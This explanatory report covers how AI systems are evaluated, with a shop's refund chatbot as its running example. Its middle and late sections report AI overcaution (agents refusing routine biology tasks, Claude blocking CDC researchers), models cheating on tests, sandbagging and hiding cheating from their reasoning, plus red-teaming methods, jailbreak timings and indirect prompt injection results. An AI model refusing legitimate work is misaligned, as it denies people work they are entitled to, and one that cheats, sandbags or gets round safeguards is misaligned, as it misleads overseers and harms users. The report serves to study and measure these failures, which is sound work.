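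The shop could interview customers who got a false refund rule from its chatbot. Some may have noticed the mistake, while others may have thrown away the packaging they needed for a return. The shop should also talk to people who gave up on the chatbot and people who never used it but were affected by a mistake, such as someone who received the product as a gift. These interviews can reveal whether people knew they could challenge an answer and which losses mattered most to them.

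Observation is useful where people can't describe their own behaviour accurately. The first calculation in this report assumed that employees catch nine in ten of the chatbot's errors when they review its drafts. Employees might sincerely say they read every draft, but an observer could find that they skim drafts when the shop is busy. If they caught only five in ten errors, the expected loss would be five times as high. In a field test, researchers can observe users and interview them afterwards.

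Interviewers can use a codebook for their notes, as readers do for transcripts. The work is slow and hard to scale, and Schwartz and colleagues note that gathering the public's views takes specialist skills.

Assessors often have to rely on expert judgement for events too rare to observe. Schwartz and colleagues warn that practitioners can reach very different conclusions about the main risks of the same system. A structured process makes such differences visible. Each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons, reads an anonymous summary of the others' answers and can then revise their own. If some experts still put the yearly chance of a serious incident at 1% and others at 20%, the assessor should report both figures, because an average would hide the disagreement.

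### How subjective the evidence is

Critics can object that people reading transcripts find what they expect to find and that researchers quote the most alarming cases. UK AISI acknowledges that its study of 6,390 transcripts needed a tighter protocol for manual reading, including a sampling method that could bound how common each problem was.

Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing the sampling method in advance, hiding the expected result from the people who read the transcripts, and reporting how often each quoted behaviour occurred. They can also publish the transcripts, as Kapoor and colleagues did. According to CAISI, public transcripts from the programming benchmark SWE-bench let outsiders assess how much a newly discovered loophole had affected its leaderboard.

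Biased selection of transcripts is a problem mainly for claims about frequency. A single transcript in which the chatbot pays a refund without an order proves that this can happen, however the reader found it. To estimate how often it happens, the shop needs a random sample of transcripts.

Some subjectivity remains even in a careful study. Researchers have to decide which behaviours belong in the codebook, although benchmark designers make a similar choice when they write a scoring rule. High agreement between readers doesn't prove that their labels are right, because they can share the same mistaken definition. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of automated methods, lists the validity of analysts' claims as an open problem.

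Transcripts are weaker evidence of why a model acted than of what it did. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so a reader may be able to tell that a model broke a rule but not why. Interviews have gaps too, because the people a system has harmed most may be the hardest to find or the least willing to talk.

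## How red-teaming works and what it finds

Records of ordinary use contain only the failures that users happened to run into. Red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so that a system's owner learns about a weakness before a fraudster does.

### The steps of an exercise

A red-teaming exercise should begin with a possible harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's red team first considers what could happen to people in the real world, then works backwards to how someone could cause it. The team finds this more useful than starting from a list of known attacks. It also considers what the system can do and where people will use it. For example, a small model with only basic knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons test.

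Suppose the shop fears that its chatbot will pay refunds it shouldn't. The threat model is the customer from the first section, who falsely claims that an employee promised a refund. The shop must decide which version of the system to test, how long the testers get and how much they may know about it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for this stage, including whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary. A dishonest customer has a chat window and a few hours, but a former employee may also know the system prompt. The shop should also set rules of engagement, such as requiring testers to use a copy of the system that can't move real money.

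After recruiting testers, the shop writes down what counts as a violation. It has to decide, for instance, whether an unearned $5 voucher is a violation or just generous service. If it waits until it has the results, it will be tempted to choose the answer that makes the chatbot look better.

Testers can try single prompts before they attack the whole system, and Japan AISI's guide treats these as separate steps. They should record every attempt, including the failures, because they can't calculate a success rate from successes alone.

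When an attempt succeeds, the testers repeat it, since a language model may answer the same message differently the next time. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* recommends reporting the result as a probability. If two tricks would cause the same loss, one that works 19 times in 20 needs fixing sooner than one that works once in 20. Because losses differ, the testers also grade each finding by severity, considering how much money is at stake and whether employees would notice.

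The repair may be outside the model, like the block on payments without a matching order. Testers then retry the original attack with variations, in case the repair stops only one wording, and check that honest customers can still get refunds. Bullwinkel and colleagues call repeated rounds of this work break-fix cycles and warn that a repair can introduce new risks. Finally, the shop adds the successful attacks to a permanent set of tests, a small private benchmark that it runs whenever it changes the chatbot.

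### What Microsoft found in its own products

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products, both models and complete applications. The red team looks for problems, and the product teams fix them.

Some of the problems were outside the model. One video-processing application relied on an outdated software component, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources. A test of the model alone would have missed this flaw. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that simple attacks written by hand often worked at least as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

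The testers sometimes played users with no criminal intent. In some operations they posed as users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone has worked to get it.

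The account consists of eight lessons and five cases that Microsoft selected from tests of its own products. It is good evidence of the kinds of fault that red-teaming can find, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. Microsoft has since set up an alliance with universities and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents the alliance as a way to identify emerging risks.

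### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

| Testers | What they tend to find | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Failures that take specialist knowledge to reach or recognise | High cost per tester, and blind spots that depend on who is chosen |
| Paid crowds | Many failures that are easy to reach | Little time per person, so difficult attacks go untested |
| Public competitions | A wide variety of attacks on many models | Prizes and judging, and participants who follow the scoring rules |
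| Automated attackers | Variations on known failures, and how often each one works | Computing costs, and harms that the automated grader can't recognise |

Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises from the early years of chatbots. Crowd testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Two other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Experts sometimes got a version without safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what information the model can provide.

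Automation makes it affordable to repeat an attack thousands of times. Forrester says basic automated testing costs $25,000 or more. But Microsoft's team found that AI graders worked well for spotting hate speech or sexual content and were less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team had to call on specialists. A sensible division of labour is for people to look for new kinds of failure and for programs to measure how often each one occurs.

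The time experts take to get past a model's safeguards can be a measure of how strong those safeguards are. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that UK AISI's testers needed about five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system. Few customers would spend seven hours trying to get a $30 refund, but they might not have to if someone else had already posted a working method online.

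### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, ran a month-long public competition with UK AISI in March and April 2025. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In each one, participants tried to make an AI agent with simulated tools break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, and participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges assessed each attempt, and human experts handled appeals. Prizes totalled $171,800. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the competition and had models in it.

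Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to cause violations, and more than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. They succeeded repeatedly against every model and on every type of behaviour tested. The published success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because the organisers divided by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Neither rate predicts how often ordinary customers would cause a violation, since the participants were competing for money.

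Participants succeeded in only 5.7% of sessions when they attacked through the chat, but in 27.1% when they attacked through outside material that the agent read. If the shop wants its chatbot to read suppliers' emails as well as customers' messages, it should test that version separately.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on others too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. A second model from the same developer would therefore be less useful for checking the first one's refunds than the shop might expect. More capable models were not consistently harder to break.

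The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. The makers of such a benchmark need new attacks to keep it current, and Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a related contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

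### Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse

Gray Swan also publishes test results for new models. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 54 models on two benchmarks of attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Some attacks consist of one message and others of a longer conversation. A model's score is the chance that one attempt gets past its safeguards.

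| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

By this measure, an attempt at chemical misuse is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't mean that a chemical attack is four times as likely, because that also depends on how useful the model's answer is and whether the person could act on it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the weakest widely available model matters a great deal.

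Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so outsiders can't check them. It also has commercial ties to companies whose models it ranks. For example, several developers, including Reflection, are sponsoring a Gray Swan contest that includes their own products. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but a buyer making an important decision would still want a second tester's results.

Its November 2026 competition shows how much the results depend on the testers. Of 4,508 participants, only 1,179 got past any model's safeguards. A business that hires two or three testers could easily hire people who would have found nothing, so their lack of findings wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

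### Scoring the request separately from the response

A model could get a perfect score for its safeguards by refusing every question about chemistry. To catch this, graders need to judge what the user asked for as well as what the model answered.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends that graders rate a request before they read the model's response, because a dangerous response makes the same request look more malicious than a harmless response does. All three writers work for Scale, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and other clients. Scale's graders follow this order, then rate the response by how much the user would still have to do to cause harm. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code, while someone who gets working code only has to choose a target.

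The two ratings together determine the severity. If a model writes a working program that scans software for weaknesses, Scale rates the finding medium when the user wanted to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Graders also rate the conversation as a whole, because several harmless-looking answers can add up to a dangerous one.

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The worst, a model that anyone can download, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of them. The leading models that companies keep on their own servers all stayed below 16%, the two best below 1%. These figures leave out refusals of legitimate requests, which Scale's full method also counts as failures. Its testers write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

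Unnecessary refusals are common in biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* gave agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones. The Next Web also reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

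Similarly, if the shop's chatbot refuses every refund, no fraudster will get one, but neither will customers with broken kettles.

### When attack success rates are comparable

In the 2025 competition, 3.4% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.8% in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition. The two contests had different models, tasks and participants, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that models had become slightly safer.

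*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons have this kind of flaw. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds under certain conditions. Comparing rates then requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that each rate measure its probability accurately (measurement validity).

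The number of tries often breaks the first requirement. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of an earlier study that compared two ways of attacking a model. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request and succeeded 89% of the time, while the second got one response per request and succeeded 31% of the time. The gap may be due more to the number of tries than to the methods. In their own experiment on an older model, Llama 2 7B, asking for 50 responses to each unaltered request succeeded on 83% of requests. The best of 17 specialised methods in another study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different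 judge.

By the same formula, the tracker's 1.4% chance of success per attempt would grow to about 51% over 50 independent attempts. The real figure is probably lower, because some requests might never succeed however often someone tries.

Even with equal numbers of tries, a high success rate isn't evidence of danger if the prompts aren't harmful. One study's 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the study's 10 prompts about political activities and found only one where compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

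Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also create a difference where none exists. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

(share of real successes that the judge detects) × α + (share of failures that it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems. On the first, the judge detects 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors created the difference. Researchers have found a similar problem in practice. Their judges often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

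A fair comparison of two systems therefore needs:

- a written definition of a violation and of the attacks that matter
- prompts that would really be harmful if the system complied
- the same number of tries, and the same access, time and skill for the attackers
- a check of the judge's errors on each system separately.

Reports should also give the test date. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio found that scores changed from one day to the next and took this as evidence that developers were adjusting their safeguards. MLCommons avoids some of these problems by testing each system with and without attacks, using the same evaluators, and reporting the difference.

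Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure can happen, since it needs no success rate.

### The charge of security theatre

In 2024, when governments had begun to recommend red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk would "verge on security theater". They had reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no agreement on what red-teaming was, who should do it or what testers should report.

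All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. A developer can repair a fault and then release the model safely, so the releases alone don't prove that the testing was for show. The bigger problem was that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked. Only three of the exercises came with public examples of harmful behaviour, and none came with a full account of its cost. Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest in that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, and they noted that outside testers usually lack the power to block one.

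They relied on public information, so they may have missed work that companies kept private. They also did not want to abandon red-teaming, which in every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Later guidance is meant to make red-teaming more systematic. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* in October 2026. The manual divides an exercise into eight phases, from planning to remediation, and calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the July draft in more detail. Under that draft, testers would agree on the rules beforehand, grade severity on a consistent scale, and report false positives as well as success rates. Each confirmed attack would be paired with a way of detecting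 it and added to the tests run on later versions of the system.

These steps answer the complaint that red-teaming was vague, and they make it easier to check whether a repair worked. But a manual can't give testers the authority to stop a release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to solving that problem. It treats red-teaming as one of several minimum steps, to be combined with limits on acceptable risk and considered when deciding whether to go ahead. The shop could apply this by deciding before the exercise that its chatbot will not get the payment tool if testers can reproduce an unauthorised refund of more than $100.

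## How much a passed or failed test proves

The shop's testers might try for weeks without obtaining an unauthorised refund. This would be a null result, a test in which no harmful output was observed. It could mean the chatbot is safe, or only that the testers made too few attempts or chose the wrong ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such results provide. The mathematics is mostly decades old, and a reader can check it with a calculator.

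### The upper bound after no failures

AdvBench is a widely used safety benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them may still have a harm rate above zero. The earlier formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance of no harm in n independent attempts, each with a probability p of causing harm:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails in 0.1% of attempts has a 59% chance of showing no failures in a test of 520 attempts.

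The upper bound is the harm rate at which a null result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the formula above equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 attempts, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. "95% confidence" means that a model with any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a null result. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. That probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

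The rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3/n, which here gives 0.58%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on medicines uses this rule when a side effect never appeared in a drug's trials.

Suppose the shop asks its chatbot 520 typical customer questions and finds no invented refund rules. At 1,000 answers a day, the upper bound is still nearly six false answers a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the shop would need 2,995 answers without a failure.

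The bound also assumes that the grader notices every harmful answer. If an AI judge recognises only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 1.15%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate the judge's errors, then adjust the threshold a model has to meet. Similarly, when a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

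### Comparing two possible harm rates

An assessor often has to choose between two accounts of a model, one in which its harm rate is unsafe (p₁) and one in which it is acceptable (p₀). The likelihood ratio compares how well each account predicts the test result. For a null result it is:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

The assessor multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 reduces them to a tenth.

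Suppose an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, an acceptable model fails on 0.5%, and the assessor initially considers the two equally likely. An unsafe model would get through 520 prompts without a failure 0.5% of the time, and an acceptable one 7.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 0.07, so a test with no failures lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 7%.

Now suppose the harm is a hundred times rarer, with an unsafe rate of 0.01% and an acceptable rate of 0.005%. The unsafe model would get a null result 94.9% of the time and the acceptable one 97.4%. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls only from 50% to 49%.

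A test with no failures is strong evidence against a common harm because an unsafe model would probably have failed at least once. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the assessor would expect about five failures in 520 prompts. If it fails on 0.01%, the expected number is 0.05, so even an unsafe model would usually pass every prompt.

Kaur calculates how many prompts a test must include for a null result to shift the odds by a given factor, when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate.

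| Shift in the odds | Unsafe rate 1% | Unsafe rate 0.1% | Unsafe rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts needed for a tenfold shift is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between the two rates. Testing for a harm that is a hundred times rarer therefore takes about a hundred times as many prompts.

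The shift in odds an assessor needs depends on how bad each mistake would be and on the initial odds. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. If the initial odds are even, the regulator needs a hundredfold shift before release is the better choice. If earlier evidence had already put the odds at ten to one in the model's favour, a tenfold shift would be enough.

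Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a null result can't produce even a twofold shift if the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model is acceptable. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

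### What a single failure proves

The same method works for a test with one failure. If the unsafe rate is 0.01% and the acceptable rate is 0.005%, one harmful answer in 520 nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. Finding none would have reduced those odds by only 3%.

For common harms, a single failure can be evidence that a model is safe. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, one failure in 520 tests divides the odds that the model is unsafe by almost seven, because an unsafe model would probably have failed more often. Four or more failures would favour the unsafe rate. Kaur reports that at a 1% harm rate, a null result (no failures) carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is correct, but less surprising given that both results favour the acceptable rate.

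A failure that testers can reproduce, however rare, proves that the harm is possible unless the grader made a mistake, but no number of tests that find no failure can prove that the harm is impossible.

### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

When an expert red-teamer sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, the messages count as one trial because they are not independent. If the expert's basic idea is wrong, all hundred may fail for that reason. A second trial would need a different tester, who knows nothing about the first attempt, to start the campaign again.

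The likelihood ratio still applies if p₁ is the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and p₀ is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur compares two imaginary kinds of campaign.

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success against an unsafe model | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of success against an acceptable model | 10% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio if the campaign finds nothing | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67 |
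| Resulting shift towards "acceptable" | 9-fold | 1.5-fold |

Both campaigns break unsafe models equally often, but Campaign B also breaks nearly all safe ones. Five unsuccessful B campaigns together shift the odds toward the model being safe 7.6-fold, less than one unsuccessful A campaign does. Campaign B's successes are also weak evidence, because each one raises the odds that the model is unsafe by only 6%. The shop could end up with a campaign like B if its testers counted every $5 goodwill voucher as a violation, since a well-behaved chatbot gives out some of those too.

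A discriminating red-teaming campaign can be much more efficient than a benchmark. One such campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no failures, when the aim is to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

To measure how likely a campaign is to find a fault in an unsafe model, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. The shop could copy its chatbot, remove the rule that tells it to check orders, and see how often testers get a refund. It should also run the campaign on a version it has good reason to think is sound, to measure false alarms. Kaur notes that developers often build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch the fault. The measured detection rate will be too high if the real model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

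*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured detection rates on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, rising to 58.0% with the best additional tool. Even if the investigator never raised a false alarm, a run that found nothing would raise the odds that the behaviour was absent only 1.6-fold at the lower detection rate and 2.4-fold at the higher one.

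These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator found one planted behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. It found another, agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 17 of 64. A positive control should therefore have the same fault the assessor is worried about. The scoring was also generous, because the investigator made ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right. An assessor who didn't know the answer would have had to work out which guess to believe.

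False alarms can be just as serious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers examined five models, two of which had been secretly trained to underperform. In the first phase, the testers flagged all three sound models and missed one of the faulty ones. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and another team had given the sound models odd habits to mislead the testers. Still, an assessor who saw only the one correct detection would have trusted the method far too much.

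For long tasks, an assessor also needs to know how much progress an agent keeps after it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task in which testers start the agent ten times at each step and it fails all 40 times. At 97.5% confidence, these failures can't rule out a success rate of about 9% at every step.

If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row to finish the task. The 40 failures then support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of doing so within 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the starting points the testers prepared.

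### Prompts that are not independent

The formulas treat every prompt as a separate piece of evidence, but benchmark makers often write several prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were nearly identical to at least one other.

Effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would provide about as much information. If the prompts come in groups of size m, it is:

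n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ measures how similar results are within a group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if each group passes or fails as a whole. For 520 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 520 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 274. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. This is a rough estimate, and Kaur recommends that published reports use a statistical model that lets the harm rate differ between groups.

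Correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each of a set of rules. The correlation among questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so the effective sample size was only about 130. Correcting for this widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Having one AI judge grade the same item repeatedly can also add little evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten such ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

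### Several answers to the same prompt

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer can differ from the share of answers that are harmful. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts (1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had collected five answers to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer would have been more useful for estimating risk, because users receive answers.

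Testers who collect only one answer can also misclassify a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the majority of 20 answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Collecting three answers per prompt reduced the disagreement to about 5%.

Even if a model's majority answer to a request is harmless, it can occasionally give a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

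Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer to correct for the change. For example, suppose the altered model answers harmfully 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. The original model's harm rate is then 10% divided by 1,000, or 0.01%.

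With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 0.01%. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 ordinary answers would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any harm. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used a related method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. They worked with two small models and artificial events, such as whether certain words appeared in the output.

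These results weaken Kaur's conclusion that no feasible benchmark can detect very rare harms, because that conclusion applies to testers who simply count failures. However, importance sampling as Angell and colleagues use it requires access to the model's internal values, which outside assessors often lack. It also estimates the risk of one prompt at a time, and small changes in wording can greatly change that risk. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated harm rate from about one in eight million to 28%.

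### Test prompts and real requests

A test that finds no harm puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. To see how closely benchmarks resemble ordinary use, Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two similarity scores, one based on shared words and the other on meaning.

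The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on one score and 0.19 on the other, but their average similarity to the real queries was only about 0.06 on both. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary traffic, and a harm rate measured on them can't be taken as the rate among ordinary users.

The comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. The 9,089 queries are a sample of ordinary use, and prompts designed to imitate attackers should differ from those. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. The shop could start by saving the messages of customers who try to cheat its chatbot.

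### Assumptions behind the figures

Kaur's formulas are sound, but many of the inputs are assumptions. Kaur did not run the benchmarks on any model. The calculations use the number of prompts in each benchmark, along with harm rates based on published estimates, which are scarce. The success rates of 90%, 85% and 10% for red-team campaigns are illustrative, and real campaigns may discriminate much less well than Campaign A.

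The prompt counts also depend on setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one. If the acceptable rate were zero, a tenfold shift at a 1% harm rate would require 230 prompts instead of 458. The count for rare harms would also fall by half, but a 0.01% rate would still require about 23,000 prompts.

The headline figures are correct, but one caption wrongly describes the evidence from one A campaign and from five B campaigns as two orders of magnitude apart. The paper's values are 3.17 and 2.92 on its logarithmic scale. Kaur works at the research lab of a security company, and such companies could benefit if buyers came to prefer skilled attacks to standard benchmarks. Readers can check the formulas but have no similar way to check the assumed harm rates. A developer can still report the upper bound without guessing the harm rate.

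## Alignment evaluations: testing what a model tends to do

Red-teaming and safety benchmarks mostly measure how a model responds when someone asks it for something harmful. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. For example, a shop's chatbot might issue a refund without permission because that is the easiest way to end an argument. An alignment evaluation gives a model the chance to deceive, cheat or exceed its permissions, and measures how often it does.

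### Building an alignment evaluation

Suppose the shop tells its chatbot that an employee must approve any refund above $100. To find out how often the chatbot would break this rule, evaluators first describe the behaviour precisely enough to count it. "Refunding more than $100 without approval" is a better description than "being untrustworthy", which is too vague, because every such refund leaves a payment record.

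The evaluators then write a scenario in which the chatbot can either follow the rule or break it. A customer demands $140 for a broken coffee machine and threatens to post a bad review. Approval takes a day, and the payment tool accepts any amount. The chatbot's instructions include the limit, and the threat and the delay give it some reason to exceed it, but it could also ask the customer to wait. If the instructions never mentioned the limit, a large refund would show only a misunderstanding. If the tool blocked large payments, the chatbot could not break the rule even if it tried.

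Next, the evaluators vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the product, the customer's name and the order of the instructions. If the chatbot breaks the rule in 2% of conversations about coffee machines and 30% of those about bicycles, it is reacting to something the evaluators didn't intend to test. They can also change one important detail, such as the threat of a bad review, to learn whether that detail causes the behaviour.

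A cheating rate describes how a model behaves under particular instructions, and changing their wording can have a large effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the cheating rate was 33.0%. It fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. But the warnings made four models cheat more, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

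Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, the evaluators run each version many times. Running 20 versions 25 times each would give the shop 500 results. Ten violations would be an overall rate of 2%, but if all ten occurred in the same version, the rate in that version would be 40%, and the shop should find out what is different about it.

Graders should score what the chatbot did rather than what it says it did, because it may tell the customer that an employee approved a payment when nobody had. They need a codebook to score behaviours that require judgement, such as misleading a customer. Evaluators should also read some transcripts to see whether the chatbot understood the rule it broke.

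The final step is to run the test on a positive control, a model expected to show the behaviour. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs, so the scenario could bring out the behaviour. Another model with the same tendency would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten runs without an attack, though one with a weaker tendency could still pass.

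### Automated auditors

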